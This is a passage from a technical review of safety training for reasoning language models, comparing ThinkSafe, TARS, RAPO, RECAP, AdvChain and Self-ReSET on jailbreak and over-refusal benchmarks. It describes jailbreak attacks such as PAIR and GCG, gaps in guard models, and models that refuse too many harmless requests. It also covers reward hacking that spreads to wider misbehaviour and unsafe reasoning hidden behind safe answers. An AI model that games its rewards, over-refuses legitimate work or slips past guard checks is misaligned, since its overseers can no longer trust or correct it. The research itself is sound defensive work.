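| 0.6B | 68.4 / 45.0 | 58.6 / 39.9 | 56.6 / 41.7 | 40.4 / 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 52.7 / 64.9 | 47.3 / 60.9 | 37.4 / 65.0 | 28.7 / 64.4 |
| 4B | 38.2 / 74.5 | 43.7 / 73.9 | 33.7 / 74.6 | 9.6 / 77.2 |
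| 8B | 35.1 / 76.1 | 41.2 / 78.7 | 24.4 / 78.6 | 9.1 / 78.4 |

ThinkSafe produced the fewest harmful responses at every size, and it refused at most 6.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The pattern continued with larger models, where the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell to 6.3% for Qwen3-14B and 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, with almost no change in reasoning. The main exception was the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, which STAR-1 made safer than ThinkSafe did (21.3% harmful responses against 27.1%), but with a three-point loss in reasoning. Lee and colleagues give no error bars across training runs, so reasoning differences of a point or two mean little.

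Two further tests suggest that these gains come from the refusal instruction rather than from self-authorship. In the first, the student wrote its own training text without the instruction, and SafeChain's five-response rule selected the prompts. Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is better, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. Without the instruction, self-written text did not improve safety in this test, although the five-response rule also removed most of the prompts that the student needed to practise.

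In the second test, Lee and colleagues kept the instruction the same but trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on each other's traces. The DeepSeek model's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's traces, compared with 8.0 points with its own. Both models got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. That would leave it at about 42%, well below the 54% of the DeepSeek model whose traces it copied, so the loss is larger than matching a weaker teacher would explain. Training on a model's own traces seems to protect its reasoning, in line with the lemma, while the safety gain seems to come mostly from what the traces contain.

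The wording of the instruction also mattered. On Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction to refuse worked about equally well whether it came before or after the prompt. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to more harmful responses after training, even though the student wrote the training data in all four versions. The advantage of simply telling the model to refuse resembles the improvement that another group got by telling DeepSeek-R1 to refuse at once.

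Removing the traces from the refusals but keeping them for harmless prompts worsened the safety average of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 29.5% to 44.4%, close to the 43.7% it had before any safety training. This is further evidence that such models need to practise refusing after some reasoning, since the same model family also failed to learn from refusals after an empty trace in the experiments described earlier. Qwen3-0.6B, however, became slightly safer when Lee and colleagues removed the traces.

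Replacing Llama-Guard with another guard, WildGuard, as the filter hardly changed the results. This doesn't fully settle the concern about using one guard both to filter the data and to score the test. Llama-Guard had rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's, so the filter removed few responses from the larger models. Llama-Guard also remained the judge in the harmfulness tests.

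### How safety reinforcement learning works

ThinkSafe's text ages as soon as training changes the student. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new text throughout. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt, each with a trace and an answer.
2. A guard, reward model or other judge gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
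3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group, which gives each rollout an advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on how much each update can gain from changing a probability, together with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, keeps the steps small.

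If one of $G = 8$ rollouts for a harmful prompt is safe and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.33$. The safe rollout has an advantage of $0.875/0.33 \approx 2.65$ and each unsafe one has $-0.125/0.33 \approx -0.38$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives 2.47 and −0.35.) In general, with $k$ safe rollouts, the advantages are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for the safe ones and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for the rest, so each safe rollout has a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group are safe.

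If all eight rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. Suppose that 2% of the model's rollouts for a prompt are safe. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one safe rollout is $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$, so about 85% of groups provide no signal. It would take 35 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing a safe answer. Similarly, once 98% of rollouts are safe, about 85% of groups are entirely safe, so the remaining failures disappear slowly.

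An average safety rate can hide this problem. A model may answer a third of harmful requests safely because it nearly always refuses some requests and almost never refuses others, in which case neither group provides much signal. The model most needs training on the second group, for which it produces few or no safe samples.

Replacing a yes-or-no reward with a continuous score does not really solve the problem. Lee and colleagues' GRPO baseline uses the guard's estimated probability that a response is safe, so exact ties are rare. But standardising the scores removes their scale. If seven unsafe answers score 0.01 and an eighth, equally unsafe, scores 0.02, the advantages are again −0.38 and 2.65, and the model learns from the guard's noise as though the eighth answer were safe.

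The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if the model writes a thousand tokens of harmful planning and then abandons the plan, the planning can get full credit too. How much this matters depends on what the judge reads, which varies across the studies below.

Developers can supply the missing safe samples through SFT on demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts, as TARS and RAPO do. Many comparisons of the two methods are therefore between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

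### TARS and RAPO

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, developed TARS, which starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,600 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. They kept this stage brief and the learning rate low because the next stage needs varied rollouts. They then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt on 2,000 prompts, a mix of harmful ones, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that look harmful.

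The reward for harmful prompts comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives the answer a score $s_i$ for each of several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1 and $1 - \max_i s_i$ otherwise. For harmless prompts, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task. A rollout that breaks the required format gets a reward of zero. The moderation tool scores only the answer, so nothing directly discourages harmful content in the trace.

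Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that started from comparable fine-tuned models and used the same prompts and similar computing time. The first continued SFT on eight DeepSeek-R1 traces per prompt, to match TARS's eight rollouts. The second used DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The third used reinforcement learning with the same rewards on a model that answered without a reasoning trace. They attacked each model with four jailbreak methods and measured compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts. TARS had the best trade-off between resisting attacks and complying with harmless prompts across different shares of harmful prompts in training.

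In PAIR attacks, another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Among properly formatted responses, the TARS model resisted 94.5% of these attacks and the SFT model 73.0%. For GCG, which searches for a string of characters that triggers compliance, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%. GCG also broke the format of the TARS model's responses more often, in 31% of cases compared with 8%, but Kim and colleagues found the TARS model safer in those cases too.

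This comparison is better controlled than most, but it doesn't isolate the source of the text. The reinforcement-learning arms had information from the moderation tool and the reward model that SFT on fixed traces lacked. The SFT traces may also have been poor examples. Kim and colleagues did not require the first-stage traces to be perfectly safe, and DeepSeek-R1's unedited traces often waver over harmful requests. Adding more harmful prompts barely made the SFT models safer, which would make sense if the quality of the traces was the limiting factor.

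In TARS, reinforcement learning without traces did better than SFT with traces when averaged over all attacks. A model that writes no trace has no late reasoning states for training to cover, so at least part of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT does not come from long reasoning. SFT with traces did better under GCG, where the attack often ended up in the trace and the model could still give a safe answer afterwards. The traces were also short, averaging between 290 and 457 tokens, depending on the topic, on a test of different kinds of harmful request. The results therefore provide little evidence about states thousands of tokens into a trace.

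Kim and colleagues also looked at how the model internally represented each prompt before it wrote anything. In a two-dimensional projection, TARS separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts more clearly than the alternatives did. Such projections can distort distances, but the result suggests that on-policy training changed how the model represents a request, which is separate from exposure bias, as well as how it continues its own text.

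On-policy sampling has its own failures. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became very short and the model began to refuse harmless requests. A stock refusal gets the maximum reward on every harmful prompt, so the reward did not encourage reasoning. Adding harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness prevented this. They also found that a longer first stage of SFT left reinforcement learning with a narrower range of outcomes. They attribute this to less varied rollouts, and similar rollouts do tend to get similar rewards.

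In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on what the trace contains, arguing that harder jailbreaks need more safety reasoning. In their simplified model, a prompt mixes one harmful idea with $k$ harmless ones, and the number of safety-related steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour was consistent with this. On the hardest of three jailbreak levels, safety-related text made up 24.8% of its traces when it refused and 6.4% when it complied. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

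RAPO first uses SFT to train the student on traces that begin with a paragraph of safety analysis. The student writes this paragraph itself under a special instruction and then continues from it, much as in ThinkSafe. The second stage uses GRPO with the sum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 if the safety paragraph suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it contains no safety reasoning. The second is 1 for a suitable final answer and −1 for an unsuitable one. The original student judges both.

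The table lists the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeed, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model complies with. "Plain GRPO" uses only the reward for the final answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 62.3 / 99.2 | 70.9 / 97.6 | 68.7 / 96.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 21.3 / 90.0 | 21.8 / 74.0 | 49.4 / 77.8 |
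| Plain GRPO | 38.5 / 95.2 | 31.4 / 95.0 | 42.5 / 95.2 |
| TARS | 35.3 / 92.0 | 26.7 / 93.8 | 44.6 / 92.4 |
| RAPO | 7.4 / 90.4 | 15.8 / 91.2 | 5.6 / 93.6 |

Plain GRPO left both Qwen models more vulnerable to jailbreaks than SFT on STAR-1's 1,000 traces, which another model wrote. This counts against the view that training on the student's current text is enough, especially since GRPO had an advantage in its prompts. Many of them came from WildTeaming, the project that also produced the WildJailbreak test, while the SFT models trained on STAR-1's own data. However, the GRPO models refused far fewer harmless requests.

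RAPO did much better than plain GRPO, although both used the same source of text in the reinforcement-learning stage. RAPO added an SFT stage and a reward for the safety paragraph. In an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B, the SFT stage alone cut the attack success rate from 70.9% to 36.1%, and reinforcement learning cut it further to 15.8%. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, the rate was 22.3%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO. If plain GRPO had no SFT stage, as the description of that baseline suggests, this nine-point difference comes from the better starting point that SFT provides. The reward for the safety paragraph accounts for the remaining 6.5 points.

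RAPO also makes late states less important by putting its safety analysis at the start of the trace, where the model is still close to the prompt. Its success is therefore compatible with the exposure-bias thesis but doesn't directly support it. In one test, fixed demonstrations did better than RAPO, with PAIR attacks on Qwen3-1.7B succeeding 17% of the time after RAPO and 14% after SFT on traces that analyse the user's intent.

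### The same prompts with and without a fixed answer

Jia and colleagues' comparison on STAR-1's prompts comes closest to changing only the form of training. They used REINFORCE++, which is similar to GRPO but also applies a KL penalty at each token, and a reward model that scores the whole response, including the trace. As shown above, reinforcement learning beat SFT on STAR-1 on both safety tests for both models. The gains were 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ, and 0.07 for both models on AIR-Bench. Switching the SFT data from SafeChain to STAR-1 gained between 0.22 and 0.39, at least three times as much in every comparison. If these results are typical, a developer with poor demonstrations would gain more from replacing them than from switching to reinforcement learning on a good data set's prompts.

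Even the small gains have more than one possible cause. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on many other people's preferences, so reinforcement learning used judgements that STAR-1's traces don't contain. Jia and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as successes, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would score higher. The good reasoning scores show that the model still answered mathematics problems, but not that it answered harmless questions about, say, medicines or locks.

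They also measured the models' average entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, at words such as "wait" and "but", where a trace often changes direction. They had all the models follow traces written by the original DeepSeek model so that the results would be comparable. On harmful prompts, entropy fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration while preserving useful exploration. However, low entropy shows only that a model is confident, and it can be confident when its reasoning is unsafe.

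Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. On the safety average, where lower is better, ThinkSafe scored 29.7% and GRPO 37.0%. GRPO was slightly ahead in reasoning (45.7% against 44.0%), but took about seven times as long. Training on text from an old copy of the student therefore improved safety more than training on text from the current student. However, the old copy was instructed to refuse and GRPO's model was not, so GRPO relied on the model producing safe answers by chance. GRPO's reward also had no term for helpfulness.

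The gap nearly closed when Lee and colleagues gave both methods the refusal instruction. Their on-policy self-distillation baseline, in which the teacher copy sees the instruction, reached a safety average of 28.9%, less than a point better than ThinkSafe, and scored 45.7% in reasoning. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts to ThinkSafe lowered its safety average to 26.4% and raised its reasoning score to 45.5%, again without any new text from the student. On this small model, at least, training on the student's current text instead of text it had written earlier brought no clear gain in safety.

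### Laboratories' own recipes

The two-stage order of TARS and RAPO resembles that of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives the relevant safety policy with each prompt and writes a trace that applies it. A judge model filters the results, and SFT then trains the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly. Like ThinkSafe, the first stage includes an instruction when the text is generated and removes it for training. Only the second stage trains on text generated by the current model. Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose the procedure's details, so outside researchers can't reproduce it exactly.

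*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that gives partial evidence on reinforcement learning in production. Some of Anthropic's models learned to cheat on programming tasks, known as reward hacking, and then began to misbehave in unrelated situations. The models wrote reasoning traces throughout. Later safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

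Sampling from the current model addresses exposure bias only in the states that the training prompts lead to. A model trained on chats will rarely reach, during training, the states that arise in the middle of a long task with tools, even if it is trained entirely on its own output. This mismatch between training and use comes from the prompts, so removing it requires a wider range of tasks, whether the model is trained on self-written traces or with reinforcement learning.

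Anthropic also used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example by saying that cheating on the task is allowed. This is meant to give the model less reason to become generally malicious. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90% and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues had to presume that the reinforcement learning was on-policy.

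### Training on a model's own bad answers

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation works better when the model being trained wrote the training text. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under an instruction to give obviously wrong answers, and kept 6,000 questions to which both models gave confident but false answers. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers and, separately, on the other's, with the instruction still in place. Training a model on exactly what it already writes would change almost nothing, so they also discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a".

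They then asked the models open questions unrelated to trivia, such as how to make money quickly, and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice. When the prompt included the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own text gave no misaligned answers when the prompt instead included a similar but harmless instruction, or one that asked for correct answers.

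Training on self-written text roughly halved the damage in GPT-4.1. In a replication with a longer instruction, it substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. So text isn't safe to train on just because the model wrote it, and training on harmful self-written text can spread the harm to other topics. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to avoid reinforcing harmful text, which could fail if the guard misses some kinds of harm.

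This experiment used SFT on text collected once, so by Song and Zheng's strict definition it is off-policy after the first update. It is closer to ThinkSafe than to GRPO, but it used the opposite kind of instruction. Unlike ThinkSafe, it kept the instruction in the prompt during training, so the model could learn to misbehave only when something similar was present. The lies in the two arms differ in style and content as well as in author, and Qwen's may have been worse examples.

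The results do fit the reasoning behind the KL lemma. Dubiński and colleagues varied the unfamiliarity of the training text in five steps for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, and text to which the model assigned lower probability produced more misalignment. Training on more probable text requires smaller changes to the model's weights, which limits unwanted side effects, including lost reasoning ability and new misbehaviour. This may be the strongest argument for self-written text in safety training, and it does not depend on the model practising recovery from its own mistakes.

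Content mattered at least as much as authorship here too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning, it was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the training instruction. When Qwen reasoned first, the rate fell to 6.3% with the reasoning traces removed from the training text and to 3.1% with them included. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces explain the wrong answers as part of a game that the user asked for. Even though DeepSeek trained on another model's text, its lowest rate was well below the 11.6% that GPT-4.1 reached on its own text, though the models and instructions differed.

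## Experiments that start training from unsafe reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on unsafe states only as often as the model enters them. Suppose 2% of a model's traces turn unsafe and it recovers from 5% of those. One rollout in a thousand then contains a recovery, so a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing one. If all 16 rollouts start in an unsafe state, the chance is 56%. The comparison within the group also becomes more useful. In an ordinary group, a trace that recovers is compared mostly with traces that never became unsafe, and all of these get the same reward. In a group that starts from an unsafe state, the update makes recovery more likely and continuing the unsafe reasoning less likely.

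*Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes the same limitation in reasoning tasks outside safety, where a model learns to continue from a failure state only through the few successful continuations it samples from that state. The paper's remedy is to pretrain the model further on text that resembles those states. Safety researchers have instead put unsafe reasoning directly into the training traces. In AdvChain, a teacher model writes both the error and its correction. RECAP takes unsafe openings from another model, and Self-ReSET restarts training from the student's own failures.

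### Demonstrations that contain an error

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on ordinary safety demonstrations produces a "snowball effect", in which a small lapse grows because the model never learned to correct one. They selected reasoning traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, taken from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a copy fine-tuned on STAR-1. They split these traces into steps and had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The average rating began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. Because of how the traces were selected, the average was bound to rise, so the result shows that such traces exist but not how common they are.

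To build 800 of the 1,000 training examples, the teacher inserts a temptation and a correction partway through a safe trace from STAR-1. The temptation begins to justify the harmful request, and the correction rejects that justification. The original trace then continues to its refusal. In the other 200 examples, the trace starts to refuse a harmless request and then corrects itself.

AdvChain edits STAR-1's traces, so comparing the two comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the inserted passages. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 9.0% of the time after AdvChain and 17.3% after STAR-1. The AdvChain model also refused far fewer harmless XSTest prompts (18.0% against 42.0%), though the 200 harmless requests in its training data probably contributed to this. The safety gain was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where jailbreaks succeeded 10.7% of the time after AdvChain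 and 13.3% after STAR-1, and STAR-1 did slightly better on HarmBench's direct requests.

Zhu and colleagues also took 150 traces that had led to refusals, had a teacher insert a shift towards compliance, and made each model continue from there. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers in 9.3% of cases after training with AdvChain and 54.7% after training with STAR-1. The test closely resembles AdvChain's training examples, so it measures recovery from a familiar kind of error. But the student wrote none of the training text, so practice in unsafe states can help without on-policy training.

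A drawback of AdvChain is that SFT raises the probability of the whole trace, including the temptation. In the experiments on software agents, training on the student's mistaken turns removed almost all of the larger model's gain. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the temptation in the prefix but excludes it from the loss.

### Openings from another model

RECAP does leave the error out of the loss. Its developers began by swapping the first 200 words of reasoning traces between models. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* reports that the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation answered 72.2% of StrongReject's harmful prompts safely on its own, but only 35.1% after an opening by the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The small model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% after an opening by the large one. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the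 change came entirely from the text it started from.

For each harmful training prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generates five reasoning traces. The developers keep one that Llama-Guard labels unsafe, or the least safe one if none gets that label, and use its first 500 words as the opening of the student's reasoning. Openings for harmless prompts come from a copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that refuses too often. Half of the safety-related prompts get an opening. The student continues from it during DAPO training, and the reward depends on the final answer.

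Trained on the same prompts, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave 72.9% safe answers on WildJailbreak with plain DAPO and 88.8% with RECAP. Helpfulness on XSTest was also higher with RECAP (91.9% against 78.0%). A 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% on WildJailbreak with DAPO and 91.7% with RECAP, with no difference on XSTest. To check the automatic judge, the developers had people rate 250 of the responses, and these raters also found RECAP safer, by about eleven points.

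Further tests show that the openings have to be unsafe and that the model also needs some training without them. When the openings were safe traces from STAR-1, the model was less safe than with plain DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by following them. When every harmful prompt had an unsafe opening, safety was lower than when an intermediate share did, because the model no longer learned to start safely on its own. Longer openings generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness fell.

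RECAP's effect carries over to prompts without an inserted unsafe opening. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP model's traces contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% for plain DAPO. When an unsafe opening was inserted, only 31% of first reflections came in the first quarter of the model's own text, so the model had not simply learned to object as soon as the inserted text ended.

The choice of outside model to write the openings made little difference. Qwen3-4B reached 90.7% on WildJailbreak with openings by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 89.9% with openings by a small Llama model, compared with 80.7% for plain DAPO. RECAP's developers suggest that openings from another model help because they expose the student to reasoning it would rarely produce itself. Zhang and colleagues argue for Self-ReSET on the opposite grounds, that such openings miss the student's own errors.

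### Restarts from the model's own failures

Self-ReSET repeats a cycle that resembles DAgger in where its states come from, but not in how it corrects them.

1. **Writing.** The student writes 16 rollouts for each prompt. As in DAgger, its own choices determine the states it reaches.
2. **Flagging.** The guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream checks the trace token by token and marks it as a failure if it turns unsafe. DAgger needs no such filter, because its expert labels every state.
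3. **Cutting.** The algorithm cuts the failed trace at the first unsafe token and keeps the text up to that point. DAgger would also train on the states after it, where the failure is more advanced.
4. **Storing.** The prompt and prefix enter a first-in-first-out buffer with room for 256 entries, so that new failures push out the oldest. DAgger keeps all its data, which gives it broader coverage but includes errors that the current learner may no longer make.
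5. **Restarting.** The student writes 16 new continuations from a stored prefix, or starts from an ordinary prompt if the buffer is empty. The reward depends only on the final answer, whereas DAgger's expert would supply the right next action.

The algorithm does not monitor restarted traces for new failures, to avoid a feedback loop in which errors build on errors. A failed attempt to recover therefore adds nothing to the buffer, whereas DAgger would collect expert labels for the states reached during that attempt.

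Without an expert, the student still has to find a recovery by chance, so the prefixes that are hardest to recover from provide little signal. Two methods for other kinds of reasoning deal with this differently. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts reinforcement learning from the openings of failed attempts at mathematics problems that the model otherwise nearly always solves. One version picks openings from which about half the continuations succeed, which gives the strongest signal because the variance of a yes-or-no reward with success rate $r$ is $r(1-r)$, and this is largest at one half. Self-ReSET, by contrast, cuts where the guard first flags the reasoning, regardless of how hard recovery is from there. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cuts failed traces at an intermediate step, samples new continuations, and keeps those that reach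 the correct answer as training data. This produces demonstrations of recovery without an expert, but only for states from which the model can already recover.

### The controlled comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with SFT, plain DAPO and RECAP on three models. The table gives the defence success rate on WildJailbreak, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts the model complies with.

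| Safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 / 91.2 | 48.8 / 96.4 | 56.0 / 98.8 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 59.6 / 99.6 | 64.0 / 100.0 | 66.8 / 100.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 75.0 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 85.2 | 75.0 / 87.6 |
| DAPO | 70.5 / 95.2 | 87.8 / 91.2 | 82.8 / 98.5 |
| RECAP | 74.9 / 94.0 | 93.0 / 94.4 | 80.2 / 96.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3 / 96.4 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 95.1 / 96.4 |

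DAPO and Self-ReSET used the same prompts, reward and algorithm, so the restarts are the main difference between them. The restarts added 20.8 points on the first model, 6.8 on the second and 12.3 on the third, although DAPO made six passes over the prompts and Self-ReSET only three. Llama-Guard scored the test answers, while a different family of guard models supervised training, so the models are less likely to have merely learned to produce answers that Llama-Guard rates as safe. This is the best evidence so far that training from unsafe reasoning improves safety more than ordinary on-policy training does.

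Self-ReSET's gains were mainly on jailbreaks. On HarmBench's direct requests, it scored 85.1% with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 86.1% for DAPO and 92.4% for SFT on STAR-1. On Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written jailbreaks about national security and public safety, Self-ReSET scored highest on all three models, with 82.4%, 87.7% and 77.2%.

Self-ReSET did not noticeably harm mathematical performance. Models trained with it scored one to three points higher than the original models on AIME 2024 and within a point of them on AIME 2025. By contrast, SFT on STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 60.0% to 46.0%.

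The comparison with RECAP is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute Self-ReSET's lead to its use of the student's own errors, but when RECAP trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it also used openings written by the original version of that model. If RECAP's main weakness were using another model's text, it should have come closest to Self-ReSET on this student, but it trailed by 16.4 points. It came closest on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trailing by 1.6 points, even though another model had written the openings.

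Other differences could explain the gap. Self-ReSET refreshes its prefixes during training, cuts them where the failure begins instead of at a fixed length, and restarts from them whenever the buffer has any. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version of RECAP because the original code was not yet public, and they gave it a yes-or-no reward. RECAP's developers had found that such a reward lowered its WildJailbreak score from 88.8% to 82.2%, still well above DAPO's 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues' version did slightly worse than DAPO on Qwen3-8B, whereas RECAP's developers reported a ten-point gain on Qwen3-4B.

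Two extra versions of Self-ReSET would help separate these causes. One would fill the buffer with another model's failures, truncated by the same rule, to test whether it matters that the student wrote the prefixes itself. The other would fill the buffer once with the student's failures and never refresh it, to test whether the prefixes need to be current.

### Recovery at different depths

Self-ReSET also had a substantially higher recovery rate on WildJailbreak and Fortress than the original models, DAPO or RECAP. In a separate test of how recovery depends on the length of the unsafe prefix, Zhang and colleagues collected unsafe traces on WildJailbreak, cut them at different lengths and had the models continue. The table gives the percentage of safe answers after prefixes of 50 tokens, 250 tokens and the full trace.

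| Safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 / 11.5 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 10.6 / 13.0 | 7.5 / 5.7 / 2.8 |
| DAPO | 31.3 / 17.6 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 35.8 / 22.0 | 56.6 / 48.1 / 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 / 21.4 / 14.5 | 72.4 / 56.9 / 40.7 | 60.4 / 45.3 / 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 / 55.0 / 39.7 | 82.1 / 76.4 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 84.9 / 81.1 |

The percentages correspond to totals of 131, 123 and 106 traces for the three models, regardless of training method. These totals are close to the number of WildJailbreak prompts on which each original model failed, so all versions of a model probably continued the same traces, which the original model wrote before safety training. If so, this comparison is fairer than the recovery rate, which scores each version on its own failures.

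Self-ReSET's recovery was stable across depths for Qwen3-8B, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recovered only about half as often from full traces as from 50-token prefixes. Zhang and colleagues' description of recovery as stable across depths therefore doesn't fit both models. Depth itself may not be the cause of the decline, because a longer unsafe prefix also contains more of the harmful plan. The longest fixed cut was at 750 tokens, so the test doesn't reach very far into long reasoning.

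RECAP's results also show no simple effect of which model wrote the openings used in training. Compared with DAPO, training with these openings doubled recovery from full traces on the Llama model, made no difference on Qwen3-8B, and added only three points on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even though the original version of that model had written the openings.

With all the methods, models recovered much less often on a test in which the unsafe reasoning is hard to recognise. After Self-ReSET training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe answers in only 23.5% of cases and R1-Distill-Llama-8B in 37%. These rates were still far better than the 2.0% and 10.5% with RECAP, or the 3.0% and 1.0% with DAPO.

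### What the guard model misses

Self-ReSET can restart only from failures that its guard model detects. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 prefixes from WildJailbreak, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. Of the prefixes the guard flagged, 94.2% were unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it rarely raises false alarms. But its accuracy was 65.7%, with 904 missed failures and 104 false alarms. These figures imply that it missed about 35% of the unsafe prefixes and flagged about 30% of the safe ones.

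The share of correct flags was high mainly because nearly nine in ten prefixes in the sample were unsafe. If safe and unsafe prefixes were equally common and the error rates stayed the same, only about 68% of flags would be correct. False alarms could therefore make up a growing share of the buffer as the student becomes safer during training.

If the guard flags safe reasoning by mistake, the student continues from a safe prefix, which mostly wastes computation. Missing unsafe reasoning is more serious. If the guard consistently overlooks one kind of harm, examples of it never enter the buffer, and the related guard that supplies the reward may also accept the harmful answers that follow. This could partly explain the poor results on unsafe reasoning that is hard to recognise, although nobody has checked how often the guard flags it.

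The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Self-ReSET's three students have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model trained in RECAP has 14 billion. Larger models may recover more often before any special training, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce but leave less room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens and tested no long tasks with tools, where reasoning could become harmful much later.

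### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Training a model to recover could also teach it that unsafe reasoning is acceptable as long as a refusal follows. The risk is most direct in AdvChain, which trains the model to write the unsafe reasoning as well as the recovery. A model that imitated these examples perfectly would write unsafe reasoning in many of its own traces. Zhu and colleagues judged the final answers, so their safety scores would not measure this.

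RECAP and Self-ReSET do not reward the unsafe opening, because they train only on what the student writes after it. However, their reward for the final answer can still weaken the pressure to avoid unsafe reasoning on ordinary prompts. Suppose that a trace turns unsafe with probability $p$ and then recovers with probability $r$, and that every safe trace leads to a safe answer. The chance of a safe answer is

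$$1 - p(1 - r).$$

Lowering $p$ by one percentage point raises the expected reward by $1-r$ points, or 0.9 points if the model recovers 10% of the time and 0.2 points if it recovers 80% of the time. As the model gets better at recovering, it therefore gains less from staying safe throughout, which matters whenever the trace itself can do harm.

One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with a method called SARA and compares it with RECAP, training both with and without unsafe openings. Without them, RECAP is essentially ordinary reinforcement learning, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward. Under an attack that starts the trace with unsafe text at test time, SARA's reasoning scored higher than RECAP's for safety awareness, by 11.1 points on one model and 22.7 on another, but its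 final answers were less safe. Adding unsafe openings to training made the models more resistant to this attack.

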